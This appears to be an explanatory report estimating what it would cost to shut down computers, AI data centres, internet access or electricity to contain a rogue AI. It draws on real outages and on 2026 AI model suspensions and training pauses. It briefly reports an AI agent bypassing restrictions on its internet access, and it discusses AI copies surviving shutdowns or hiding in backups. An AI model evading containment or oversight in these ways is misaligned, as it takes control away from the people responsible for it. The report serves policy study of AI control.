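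1. Power and cooling. Operators get the cooling running and switch servers on in batches, since starting them all at once could overload the electrical supply. Some parts that had run continuously for years will fail when someone turns them back on.
2. Name and identity services. Name services tell each computer where to find the others, and identity services check who is allowed to log in. Without them, thousands of working servers may be useless, as happened when AWS lost a single address record. These services are also the most valuable place for an intruder to hide, which is why the Co-op had to rebuild its identity systems before reconnecting anything else.
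3. Clean backups. Staff reload programs and data from copies made before the intrusion, if they can work out when it began.
4. Data reconciliation. Staff compare records that different systems kept during the shutdown, and enter whatever people wrote down on paper. The Co-op's funeral business kept every funeral on schedule using paper forms, then had to bring its digital records up to date.
5. Backlogs. Workers deal with the orders, payments and deliveries that piled up. When JLR restored its invoicing capacity in late September, it first had to clear overdue payments to suppliers, according to JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025).

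Restoring from backups is likely to be the hardest step after an attack by an AI. M&S's intruders were in its systems for two days before anyone noticed, so a backup from the second day might have contained their software. If an AI had been inside for six months, a company would need a backup at least six months old to trust it completely. It would then lose six months of records, or have to copy the newer ones across and check them for anything harmful.

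Copying the data also takes time. A hospital group with 500 terabytes of records and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would need at least 4.6 days to reload them.

Security measures slow down the work too. Early in M&S's recovery, everyone working on its systems had to be inside a protected data centre. Norman said this took longer than using contractors around the world, but it stopped the intruders from following the workers into the systems. In a national blackout, a company's engineers would have to work on site because they couldn't log in remotely.

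### Why systems that depend on each other return slowly

If ten systems each take two days to restore and ten teams can work on them separately, all ten are back in two days. If each system needs the previous one to be running, the work takes 20 days, and adding more teams doesn't help much. Real organisations fall in between. Some also discover circular dependencies, for example when the staff who repair the login system need that same system to log in.

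The same thing happens between companies. Suppose a car factory needs parts from ten suppliers, and each has a 90% chance of being ready after a week. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are ready is 35%. The factory can run on stored parts for a while, but many car factories keep small stocks to save money.

Suppliers can also run out of cash while they wait. JLR introduced £500 million of financing so that qualifying suppliers could be paid earlier than usual, when it scheduled production. It also obtained a government-guaranteed loan of £1.5 billion. These loans aren't part of the economic loss, because JLR has to repay them, but the loss would have been larger if a supplier had gone bankrupt before the restart. Disconnecting a whole country would put thousands of companies in JLR's position at the same time.

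JLR's production stopped for 37 days and took about another 38 to return to normal. If output rose steadily during those 38 days, JLR lost the equivalent of roughly 19 more days of production, so the gradual restart increased the lost output by about half.

### A two-day shutdown with a three-week return

Restarting accounts for a much larger share of the total cost when the shutdown is short. Suppose a government cuts off a country's internet for two days, at a cost of $100 million a day. Services then come back over three weeks, as the daily loss falls to 60%, 30% and then 10% of its original level. Checking and repairing equipment costs another $50 million.

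| Period | Days | Loss per day | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shutdown | 2 | $100 million | $200 million |
| First week of return | 7 | $60 million | $420 million |
| Second week | 7 | $30 million | $210 million |
| Third week | 7 | $10 million | $70 million |
| Checks and repairs | – | – | $50 million |
| Total | 23 | – | $950 million |

The three-week recovery costs as much as seven more days completely offline. This makes the total almost five times the $200 million estimate obtained by multiplying the daily cost by two days.

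The total cost depends heavily on how quickly the most valuable services come back. If the daily loss fell to 30% in the first week, 10% in the second and nothing in the third, the total would be $530 million. If it fell more slowly, to 90%, 60% and 30%, the total would be $1.51 billion. A government could therefore save a lot of money by restoring payments and deliveries first, if it could check those systems without delaying everything else.

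These percentages are assumptions, but it isn't unusual for recovery to take far longer than the original problem. In the AWS outage, restoring the rest of the region took more than four times as long as repairing the original fault. Colonial Pipeline is a counterexample, since it stopped for five days and took only a few more to recover. But a pipeline is simpler to restart than an economy, and Colonial didn't have to search millions of other people's computers.

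The total also assumes that the first attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of leaving a copy of the AI intact, and the government has to repeat the whole process whenever that happens. The expected cost then rises from $950 million to about $1.19 billion, not counting any damage the AI does between shutdowns.

Suppose the government could reduce the chance of failure to 5% by keeping everything off for three more days for extra checks. Each attempt would cost $1.25 billion, and the expected total would be about $1.32 billion. The extra checks aren't worth it on the cost of shutdowns alone, but they become worthwhile if the AI would do more than $650 million of damage each time it returned.

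## What would it cost to power down AI data centres?

A day without frontier AI services (those built on the most capable models) would probably cost their users around $1 billion worldwide at late-2026 levels of use. This is a rough estimate based on assumptions, because nobody seems to have published a measured loss from any of the 2026 AI stoppages. Cutting the power to AI data centres would cost more, since many of them also run ordinary cloud services.

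Three kinds of order could stop an AI company's computers, and the cost of each would fall on different people:

- Stopping training. The company stops building new models but keeps serving its existing ones. It pays for chips that earn nothing, and customers notice only later, if a new model arrives late.
- Suspending a model. Customers lose the model at once, and the company loses what they would have paid for it.
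- Cutting power to a site. Every organisation with work there loses service, including those that don't use AI.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-documented case is a suspension in June 2026, just after Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

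The main events were:

- Tuesday 9 June: Anthropic releases both models.
- Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. in Washington: the order arrives, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- The same evening, by 9:59 p.m.: customers' programs that call either model get an error message pointing them to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to aicentral's *Grounded*.
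- 26 June: the government lets Mythos 5 return to some American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- 30 June: the government lifts the controls.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services, with the big cloud platforms to follow as quickly as possible.

Press reports often describe this as a two-week suspension, but most users lost access for about 19 days.

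All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so someone typing questions into Claude could switch to Opus 4.8. For companies that had built Fable 5 into their software, the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised searching internal tools, sales platforms and customer workflows for anything that still called the suspended models. An automated process that received the error would have stopped until someone switched it to another model, unless its programmers had prepared a fallback.

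Switching to a different company takes longer. The federal government blacklisted Anthropic in March, and about three months later the US Department of War claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). The department was publicly feuding with Anthropic, so it had a reason to make the move look easy, yet even by its own account up to a third of the workflows had not been moved.

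Anthropic has not published a figure for the cost of the suspension. Its prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists the episode as an example of government action that could harm its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

A rough ceiling on the lost revenue is $265 million. Anthropic's revenue from April to June was $11.56 billion, or $127 million a day. Later in the summer, Fable 5 accounted for 11% of American companies' spending on Anthropic's tools, according to data from the payments firm Ramp reported in Channel 24's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*. If the share had been the same in June and nobody had switched to another Claude model, Anthropic would have lost about $14 million a day for 19 days.

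The real loss was probably far smaller. The model was three days old, and many customers must have paid for Opus 4.8 instead. Subscribers were also due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. The suspension took away most of this free period, a loss for subscribers that cost Anthropic little or no revenue.

Customers were unlikely to receive compensation. As the legal site Mondaq points out, Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for any resulting losses.

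Anthropic's accounts don't show the loss either. Revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but almost all of the suspension fell in the second. Competition may explain the slowdown better, because OpenAI had cut its prices and released strong new models. Investors don't seem to have lost confidence. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May and sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its stock market listing in November.

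Some disruption outlasted the suspension. Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique that had worried the government. The company acknowledges that the filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The order may also have prevented very little. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 did. If so, nearly all of the cost was self-inflicted. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail.

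Suspending a widely used model to stop a rogue AI would almost certainly cost more than suspending Fable 5 did. Few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and its supplier had a close substitute ready. The order also came on a Friday evening, so many American and European firms had a weekend to adjust their software.

### The training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own training in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

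In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus also mentions a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

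Neither company seems to have put a price on any of these delays. OpenAI's customers probably noticed little at first. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion between July and September, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

The cost may come later. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue (its sales rate extended over a full year) had been flat for two months at about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Delayed models could be part of the reason, but so could lower prices or stronger rivals.

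Anthropic's spending gives an idea of what idle chips could cost. Its computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. For the first nine months of the year, they rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). These figures imply it spent about $9.8 billion from July to September, or $107 million a day.

If a company with that bill used half its computing for training, stopped all training for two weeks and left those chips idle, it would waste about $750 million. The actual pauses covered only some kinds of training, and a company can often use the freed chips to serve customers or run safer experiments, so a voluntary pause is much cheaper than an order to switch the chips off.

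### What AI companies would lose

If every frontier service stopped, the companies' revenue would be the easiest loss to estimate. The table covers Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google, Meta and others, whose AI revenue is harder to separate from the rest of their business.

| Item | One day | 30 days | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $186 million | $5.6 billion | Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion in a regulatory filing, times four, divided by 365 |
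| OpenAI's revenue | $137 million | $4.1 billion | Press report of about $50 billion a year, not a public filing |
| Anthropic's computing bill | $107 million | $3.2 billion | Calculated from filings |

OpenAI's figure is the less reliable of the two. The unnamed source's $10 billion for the third quarter comes to only $109 million a day, and The Straits Times notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

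The companies also wouldn't lose all this revenue in a short shutdown. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so its income would fall immediately. It would recover some of that income when programmers caught up on postponed work. ChatGPT's subscribers pay by the month, so OpenAI would keep most of their money after one day offline unless it gave refunds. After a month offline, many subscribers would cancel.

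AI companies' computing bills continue during a shutdown. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would pay about $100 million for each day offline, unless the contract excuses payment during a government-ordered shutdown.

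A company that owns its chips has a similar problem, because the chips lose value as better ones come out. If a one-gigawatt site holds $30 billion of chips that need replacing after five years, they lose an average of $16.4 million of value a day. Switching the site off saves 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day, worth only about $1.4 million at $60 per megawatt-hour.

In a shutdown, society loses the work the chips would have done. The shutdown doesn't cause this depreciation, since the chips would have aged anyway, but depreciation is a rough estimate of the minimum the owner expected that work to be worth.

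### What users would lose

The loss to users is larger and much harder to measure. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies a total of almost 1.2 billion.

The next table shows the loss for three guesses at how much time ChatGPT saves each paying customer per working day. It assumes that they all use it for work, that an hour of their time is worth $30, and that the month has 22 working days. The last column also assumes that users find ways to avoid half of the loss after the first five working days.

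| Time saved per day | Loss in one working day | Loss in a month | Loss in a month with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $250 million | $5.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 20 minutes | $1 billion | $22 billion | $13.5 billion |
| 60 minutes | $3 billion | $66 billion | $40.5 billion |

The middle row seems the most reasonable, but that is a judgement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors knowledge workers created $40 trillion of value in 2025. Over about 250 working days, that is $160 billion a day, so a loss of $1 billion would be 0.6% of the value of one day's knowledge work worldwide.

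Some workers would lose far more than 20 minutes. In the first two days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, programmers lost the equivalent of about four hours of work a day, although they probably rely on AI more than most people do.

The table leaves out Claude's customers and more than a billion people who use ChatGPT for free. It also counts every subscriber as a worker, though some subscribe only for help with holiday plans or homework. The omissions are probably larger than the overcount, so $1 billion a day is more likely too low than too high.

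The daily loss could fall or rise over a month. Users would learn to manage with search engines, colleagues and weaker models, but some work can't be postponed indefinitely. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent signs up new clients, runs the compliance checks and enters their details in the billing system. The practice might tolerate a few days without new clients, but several weeks could be disastrous.

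Substitution also depends on what the government switches off. If it suspends one model, users can move to another. Many American companies already give routine work to cheaper models, including Chinese ones that anyone can download, according to Ramp's data. But if the government powers down the data centres, it shuts off many of the chips that could run those substitutes. The remaining services would probably be overloaded or raise their prices.

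### Why these losses can't be added together

A customer who can't buy an AI service keeps the money, so adding the AI company's lost revenue to the full value of the customer's lost work counts the same loss twice.

Suppose a law firm pays an AI company $100 a day and gets $300 of useful work in return. The AI company spends $10 on electricity to provide the service and $60 on chips that it has to pay for whether they run or not. If the service stops for a day:

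1. The law firm loses $300 of work but saves the $100 fee, so it is $200 worse off.
2. The AI company loses $100 of revenue but saves $10 of electricity, so it is $90 worse off.
3. Together they lose $290.

The total shouldn't include the chips as well as the work and the revenue, because the AI company would have used part of its $100 revenue to pay for the chips. Adding all three would give $460, which counts the chips twice.

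The example also shows why revenue can understate the loss. The AI company's revenue is only $100, but the two firms together lose $290. Customers normally buy a service because they expect it to be worth more than its price. The gap between value and revenue is widest for free users, who bring in little or no money.

Substitution, by contrast, reduces the loss. If the law firm can pay $50 for a weaker model that does $250 worth of the same work, its loss falls from $200 to nothing, because it gets work worth $50 less for $50 less money. The AI company still loses $90, but the rival selling the weaker model gains most of the $50.

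### Cutting the power

According to Mondaq, nearly all AI systems run in third-party data centres. Some are built for AI alone, but others also run payroll systems, online shops and hospital software. If losses matched the hourly rate of the AWS outage in October 2025, closing the northern Virginia cloud region for a day would cost American companies $0.8–1.1 billion. Closing one region that runs both AI and other services could therefore cost about as much per day as losing frontier AI services worldwide.

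If power is cut abruptly, servers also lose any unsaved data in memory, so a database might have to check thousands of half-finished transactions before it can reopen. An orderly shutdown would avoid most of this.

A sudden power cut destroys the work a training run has done since its last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the half-trained model. Suppose a run uses $10 million of computing a day and saves a checkpoint every three hours. It would lose an hour and a half of work on average, worth about $625,000. If engineers need 12 hours to restart the run, the delay costs another $5 million.

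The cost is much higher if investigators suspect that the model became dangerous during training, because they can't simply continue from the latest checkpoint. Going back to one from 30 days earlier would waste $300 million of computing, and abandoning the run after 90 days would waste $900 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the power cut itself could be a minor part of the total cost.

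Shutting down data centres suddenly could also disrupt the power grid. Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use from moment to moment. If a one-gigawatt site disconnects suddenly, there is too much supply, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise until other equipment corrects them. A grid serving 100 gigawatts of demand would lose only 1% of that demand and could probably cope. On a grid serving 10 gigawatts, or if several large sites disconnected at once, power stations might shut down to avoid damage, leaving homes without electricity.

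Operators could reduce the site's power gradually over an hour, which is safer for the grid but gives the AI an extra hour. If backup generators took over, the grid would suddenly lose the site's demand while the servers kept running.

### The cost grows as firms hand over more work

Companies increased their use of AI quickly in 2026. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from just over 950 a year earlier. They include all ten of the largest American companies by revenue and more than half of the largest 500. Existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had the year before.

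More than half of these large customers used both Anthropic's own applications and the platform for building Claude into other software, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. Losing Claude could therefore both stop automated processes and slow down the staff who would have to take over the work.

NDTV quotes Papernot's warning that cutting off computing power will become harder as companies and institutions automate more, because a shutdown would also make their legitimate work "grind to a stop". He calls the cost enormous but doesn't estimate it.

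The cost of a shutdown depends as much on how firms use AI as on how much they use it. Suppose a firm produces $50,000 of work a day. At first its staff use AI as an assistant, and losing it would slow them down by 5%, which would cost $2,500 a day. Two years later the AI does 30% of the work by itself, and the people who used to do that work have left. A shutdown would now cost $15,000 a day until the firm could hire and train replacements. That is six times the earlier cost, though the firm's AI bill might have risen much less.

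AI companies are encouraging this kind of use. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for high-volume tasks such as processing invoices and entering data. When prices fall, revenue becomes a worse measure of dependence on AI. OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November could mean that usage had stopped growing, or that customers were using more at lower prices.

Many companies aren't ready to stop individual AI agents. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% worked at organisations without a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro. A firm that can't stop one misbehaving agent may have to disconnect all of them and lose the work they do.

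AI companies depend on their own models too. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. If Anthropic had to switch off every copy of Claude, its engineers would have to fix the problem without it.

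## What would it cost to disconnect a region, a country or the world?

A day without the internet would probably cost the United States between $3 billion and $36 billion, and the world between $12 billion and $140 billion. These figures are calculated from GDP, because no large, rich country has ever switched off its internet. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much of a modern economy would stop.

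### Totals for a day, a week and a month

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the United States to produce $32.64 trillion in 2026 and the world just over $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). An older IMF projection, reported by StatisticsTimes (2026), puts the European Union (EU) at $22.5 trillion. These annual figures average out to about $89 billion a day for the United States, $62 billion for the EU and $351 billion for the world.

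Other published GDP figures would change the results by only a few per cent. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), from April, has $126.3 trillion for the world, and Trading Economics' *European Union* gives $21.2 trillion for the EU in 2025. The share of output that stops matters far more, and three values cover most of the plausible range:

- Low: 3.5%, from Iran's official estimates. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) converts the communications minister's figure into $32–38 million a day, depending on the exchange rate. With the IMF's estimate of Iran's GDP, $371.2 billion, that is 3.1–3.7% of a day's output.
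- Middle: 10%, a guess at the digital share of a rich economy today. The projections that West used for 2016 ran from 1.5% to 12.4%.
- High: 40%, if half of all output needs a connection and four-fifths of that half stops. This is also a guess, well above the 25% estimated for Rajasthan.

The table multiplies each share by GDP and by the number of days. It contains no measured losses.

| Area | Share lost | One day | One week | 30 days |
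|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.5% | $3.1 billion | $22 billion | $94 billion |
| United States | 10% | $8.9 billion | $63 billion | $268 billion |
| United States | 40% | $36 billion | $250 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| European Union | 3.5% | $2.2 billion | $15 billion | $65 billion |
| European Union | 10% | $6.2 billion | $43 billion | $185 billion |
| European Union | 40% | $25 billion | $173 billion | $740 billion |
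| World | 3.5% | $12 billion | $86 billion | $368 billion |
| World | 10% | $35 billion | $245 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| World | 40% | $140 billion | $982 billion | $4.2 trillion |

In the high case, 30 days offline would cost the world 3.3% of a year's output. World output fell by 3.0% in 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic, according to the IMF. It would probably have grown by almost 3% otherwise, so in the high case the world would lose about half as much output in one month as it did in the pandemic's first year.

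Published estimates for rich countries vary almost as widely. West's method, with a 6% digital share and its multiplier, gives 15.2% of GDP, or about $13.6 billion a day for today's American economy. COST's figure for Canada works out to 9–12% of GDP. Deloitte's rate for highly connected countries gives only about $800 million a day for 340 million Americans. COST's result is close to the middle case but supports it only weakly, because COST also relies on a measure of how digital the economy is. A global estimate from any of these methods would have the same problems.

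The low share is uncertain too. Other Iranian officials gave smaller figures, but these covered different losses. A deputy minister put direct losses in the digital sector at $14.1 million a day, according to Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*. An official of the industry's guild estimated $10–15 million, including indirect losses, in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*. The communications minister himself attributed only $3.5 million a day to the core of the digital economy, mainly network operators, according to CE Report's *Iran’s economy faces massive losses amid prolonged internet shutdown*.

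Afshin Kolahi's higher estimate for the Chamber of Commerce is probably $70–80 million a day, or 7–8% of GDP. TRT Haber's account implied $100–120 million, but ASL19 quotes him at length, and he describes the indirect loss as "the same amount" as the direct loss of $30–40 million.

ASL19 estimates the direct loss at about $40 million a day by multiplying Iran's daily GDP by the digital economy's 4% share of it, so the estimate has the same weaknesses as West's formula. ASL19 thinks the indirect loss could be about as large.

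The same arithmetic works for a single region, using that region's output. A region that produces 4% of American GDP makes about $3.6 billion a day, so a 10% loss would cost it about $360 million a day. The country could lose less, because customers can buy from suppliers elsewhere. It could also lose more, if factories in other states need a part that only this region makes or if the region's data centres serve the rest of the country.

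### Why the daily cost changes

The totals for a week and a month are calculated as if each day cost the same. But the first few hours of a shutdown would probably cost many firms little, because they can catch up later. The main exceptions are businesses that can't postpone their work, such as airlines and takeaway restaurants.

Within days, the problems reach people who hardly use the internet at work:

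- Payments. Shops can take cash, but many customers carry little, and cash machines need a connection to check their accounts.
- Logistics. Warehouses still have goods, but drivers don't know what to collect or where to take it. Fresh food spoils first.
- Pharmacies. Many receive prescriptions electronically and keep only a few days' stock of common medicines. A pharmacist can accept paper prescriptions, but also needs a way to reorder insulin.
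- Fuel. Filling stations need working payment terminals and regular deliveries. Drivers may also fill their tanks early because they expect a shortage, as many did when Colonial Pipeline stopped.

Within weeks, firms start to run out of parts and money. Suppose a wholesaler pays $10,000 a day in wages, rent and loan instalments, and normally earns $11,000 a day after paying for its stock. If it earns only $4,000 a day during a blackout, it loses $6,000 a day, and $200,000 of savings lasts 33 days. It would survive a two-week blackout, but a five-week one would bankrupt it, and the losses would continue after the internet returned. Its bank and unpaid suppliers would also lose money, and might then lend less to other firms.

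Iran's government said during the January shutdown that many online businesses couldn't survive more than three weeks offline, according to SBS. The second shutdown lasted about four times as long. In IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*, Kolahi, an interested party, warned that 300,000–500,000 people working in small online businesses faced ruin and said only about 3% of digital workers had insurance. The estimate is not based on a count of bankruptcies.

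Getting one firm back online may not help it if its customers are still offline. An Iranian quoted by DW could sometimes connect, but the customers couldn't. The economist Hassan Mansur told DW that the shutdown had affected around 70% of all Iranian businesses in some way. That could include firms that lost all their orders and firms that just had slow email, so it doesn't mean that most of the economy stopped. He also said that revenue at online businesses had fallen by an estimated 50–90%.

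The daily cost can also fall. During the second shutdown in Iran, state-backed telecoms companies began selling "Pro Internet" access to selected businesses, and the Chamber of Commerce said 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register. This probably helped large firms recover some of their trade, but not small shops that sold through Instagram.

The next table, in which all the percentages are invented, shows how much this matters for the United States. In both versions, firms make up much of the first day's lost work later, so only 4% of that day's output is lost for good. The daily loss then rises as firms run down their stocks. After the first week, it keeps rising in one version and falls in the other as people find workarounds.

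| Period | Share lost if problems spread | Share lost if firms adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Days 2–7 | 15% | 15% |
| Days 8–30 | 25% | 8% |
| Total for 30 days | $598 billion | $249 billion |

Multiplying the first day's loss by 30 gives only $107 billion, which underestimates the total in both versions. The version in which problems spread seems more likely for a complete blackout, since most workarounds need some kind of network.

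### How losses spread between industries

Economists trace these knock-on losses with input-output models, which record how much each industry buys from the others. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. An example with two industries shows how it works.

Suppose factories need $0.20 of online services for every $1 of goods they make, and service companies need $0.10 of goods for every $1 of services. Then:

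> services output = 0.2 × factory output + services sold to households
>
> factory output = 0.1 × services output + goods sold to households

On a normal day, service companies produce $100 million and factories produce $200 million. The factories use $40 million of the services and the service companies use $10 million of the goods. Households buy the remaining $60 million of services and $190 million of goods, so GDP is $250 million.

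The simplest calculation starts from demand. If households buy $30 million less in services, service companies buy fewer goods from factories, which in turn buy slightly fewer services. Solving the two equations shows that services output falls by $30.6 million and factory output by $3.1 million. GDP falls by only $30 million, because the $33.7 million in lost sales counts some of the same value twice.

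In a shutdown, supply shortages probably matter more. Suppose the service companies can deliver only half their normal output, $50 million, and the factories have no substitute. The result depends on who gets the remaining services.

| Situation | Services output | Factory output | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | $100 million | $200 million | $250 million |
| Services halved, every customer gets half | $50 million | $100 million | $125 million |
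| Services halved, factories served first | $50 million | $200 million | $205 million |

If everyone gets half their usual services, the factories must halve production even though their machines still work. GDP falls by $125 million, nearly three times the service companies' loss of $45 million. If the factories are served first, they lose nothing and GDP falls by $45 million. Households then get only $10 million of services instead of their usual $60 million, and their loss may be greater than the fall in GDP.

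The assumption that factories can't manage with fewer services is too pessimistic for many firms, especially at first. A factory with a week of printed orders and spare parts can run for that week. Modellers can account for stocks and substitutes, but they need to know how long each industry can manage without each input. Few firms have tested how long they could run without the internet, so a detailed model would contain many guesses.

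These models also assume that the economy returns to its old pattern once supplies resume. They don't account for businesses that close before then, such as wholesalers, unless the modeller adds bankruptcies separately.

### Isolating a country

People in an isolated country can still use local banks, shops and messaging services if everything those services need is also inside the country.

Iran has spent years building domestic platforms, so its figures show what isolation costs a country that has prepared for it. People lost access to foreign search engines, email and social networks, according to Iran International, and the cut hurt online retailers and freelancers who depended on global connections. Officials justified the restrictions partly as a defence against cyberattacks, and a government would give a similar reason for isolating a country from a rogue AI.

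Iran International puts the digital economy at 5–6% of Iran's GDP, while ASL19 uses 4%. At 5–6%, the official loss of about $35 million a day is roughly 60–70% of the digital sector's output, which would fit a sector that kept some of its domestic business. But domestic alternatives replaced only part of what people had lost. Mansur told DW that lost income from Instagram, Telegram and WhatsApp came to an estimated $185 million in January. Over the 20-day shutdown, that is about $9 million a day, roughly a quarter of the official loss.

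Most rich countries trade more with the outside world than Iran does, and international sanctions had already cut Iran off from many foreign services. Their losses would fall mainly into three areas:

- Trade. Suppose a country with a GDP of $1 billion a day exports $300 million of goods and services a day, and delivers $80 million of that online as software, design work or customer support. The online exports stop at once, a loss of up to 8% of GDP. Ships that are already loaded can still sail, but new orders and customs forms have to go by telephone or on paper.
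- Foreign cloud services. A dentist in Lisbon may keep her patient records on a server in Ireland. She still has a working internet connection after Portugal isolates itself, but she can't open the records. Her software may also fail if the data are in Portugal but the login system is abroad.
- Software updates. Their absence costs almost nothing in the first few days and more each week. Some programs stop when they can't confirm their licence with the manufacturer. Secure websites also need certificates that expire and have to be renewed, often by an organisation abroad. If certificates last 90 days and their expiry dates are evenly spread, a third of them will lapse during a 30-day isolation. Computers also miss repairs for newly discovered security flaws, which an AI already inside the country could exploit.

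The cost depends heavily on the size of the isolated area. If the whole EU cut its outside links together, the dentist in Lisbon could still reach her server in Ireland. If all 27 members isolated themselves separately, she would lose that access, and trade within the EU would suffer too. Isolating one large area therefore costs less than isolating each of its parts, but it gives the AI more computers to spread to if a copy is already inside.

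A country that isolates itself also imposes costs on other countries. The largest cloud companies are American, so if the United States cut itself off, it would keep many of the services it uses, but customers abroad could lose theirs. An estimate that counted only American GDP would leave out those losses.

A few days of isolation would probably cost a rich country less than a blackout, perhaps between the low and middle cases in the first table. This estimate is a judgement. A small country that keeps most of its data abroad could easily lose more.

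### Cutting the electricity

The Iberian blackout is the best recent guide to the cost of cutting electricity. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:30 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025, and most places were without it for about ten hours. The blackout was an accident, so the operators began restoring power immediately.

CEOE, Spain's main employers' association, estimated the loss at €1.6 billion, which is about 0.1% of annual GDP or 37% of a day's output. The investment bank RBC estimated €2.25–4.5 billion, roughly half to all of a day's output. Both estimates appeared within days, before anyone could know how much work people would make up later. National statistics can't show the true loss, because 0.1% of GDP is hard to detect in a year when Spain's economy grew by 2.8%.

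If a similar blackout cost the same share of GDP as CEOE estimated, the United States would lose about $33 billion and the EU about $23 billion. These figures are almost four times the middle estimates for a day without internet, even though the power failed after many people had finished their morning's work. A full day without electricity would cost more. That cost would include most of the cost of an internet blackout, since home routers stop at once and mobile masts have limited backup power.

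Restoring the grid after a deliberate cut could also be harder. Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco. If a government cut power across a whole continent, there might be no working grid nearby to supply that electricity.

More is known about deaths from power cuts than about deaths from internet shutdowns. Authorities and news reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the Iberian blackout, from causes such as generator fumes and candle fires. Counts like these miss people who died because an illness got worse. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared total deaths in New York during the August 2003 power failure with the number expected on those dates. They found about 90 extra deaths, most from disease rather than accidents.

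If a blackout of about a day killed people across the United States at the same rate as in New York, roughly 3,800 would die. At $10 million per death, that is $38 billion, slightly more than the economic loss based on CEOE's figure. The true number could be quite different, because unusually many New Yorkers live in tall buildings and the power failed there in hot weather. In a longer blackout, deaths per day would probably rise as hospitals ran out of generator fuel and water pumps stopped. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people, but does not estimate how many would die.

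There seems to be no comparable study of an internet blackout. People would find it harder to call an ambulance if telephones failed too, as some Rogers customers did in 2022. The number of resulting deaths is unknown, and the totals in the first table exclude them. In the United States, 900 deaths valued at $10 million each would double the middle estimate for one day.

### Disconnecting the world

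A complete global shutdown is probably impossible. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread around the world. He concludes that the internet has too many separate routes and owners for anyone to disconnect all of it quickly. Even a large physical shutdown would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every country would have to agree to it. Private cables and satellite links would probably still carry some traffic.

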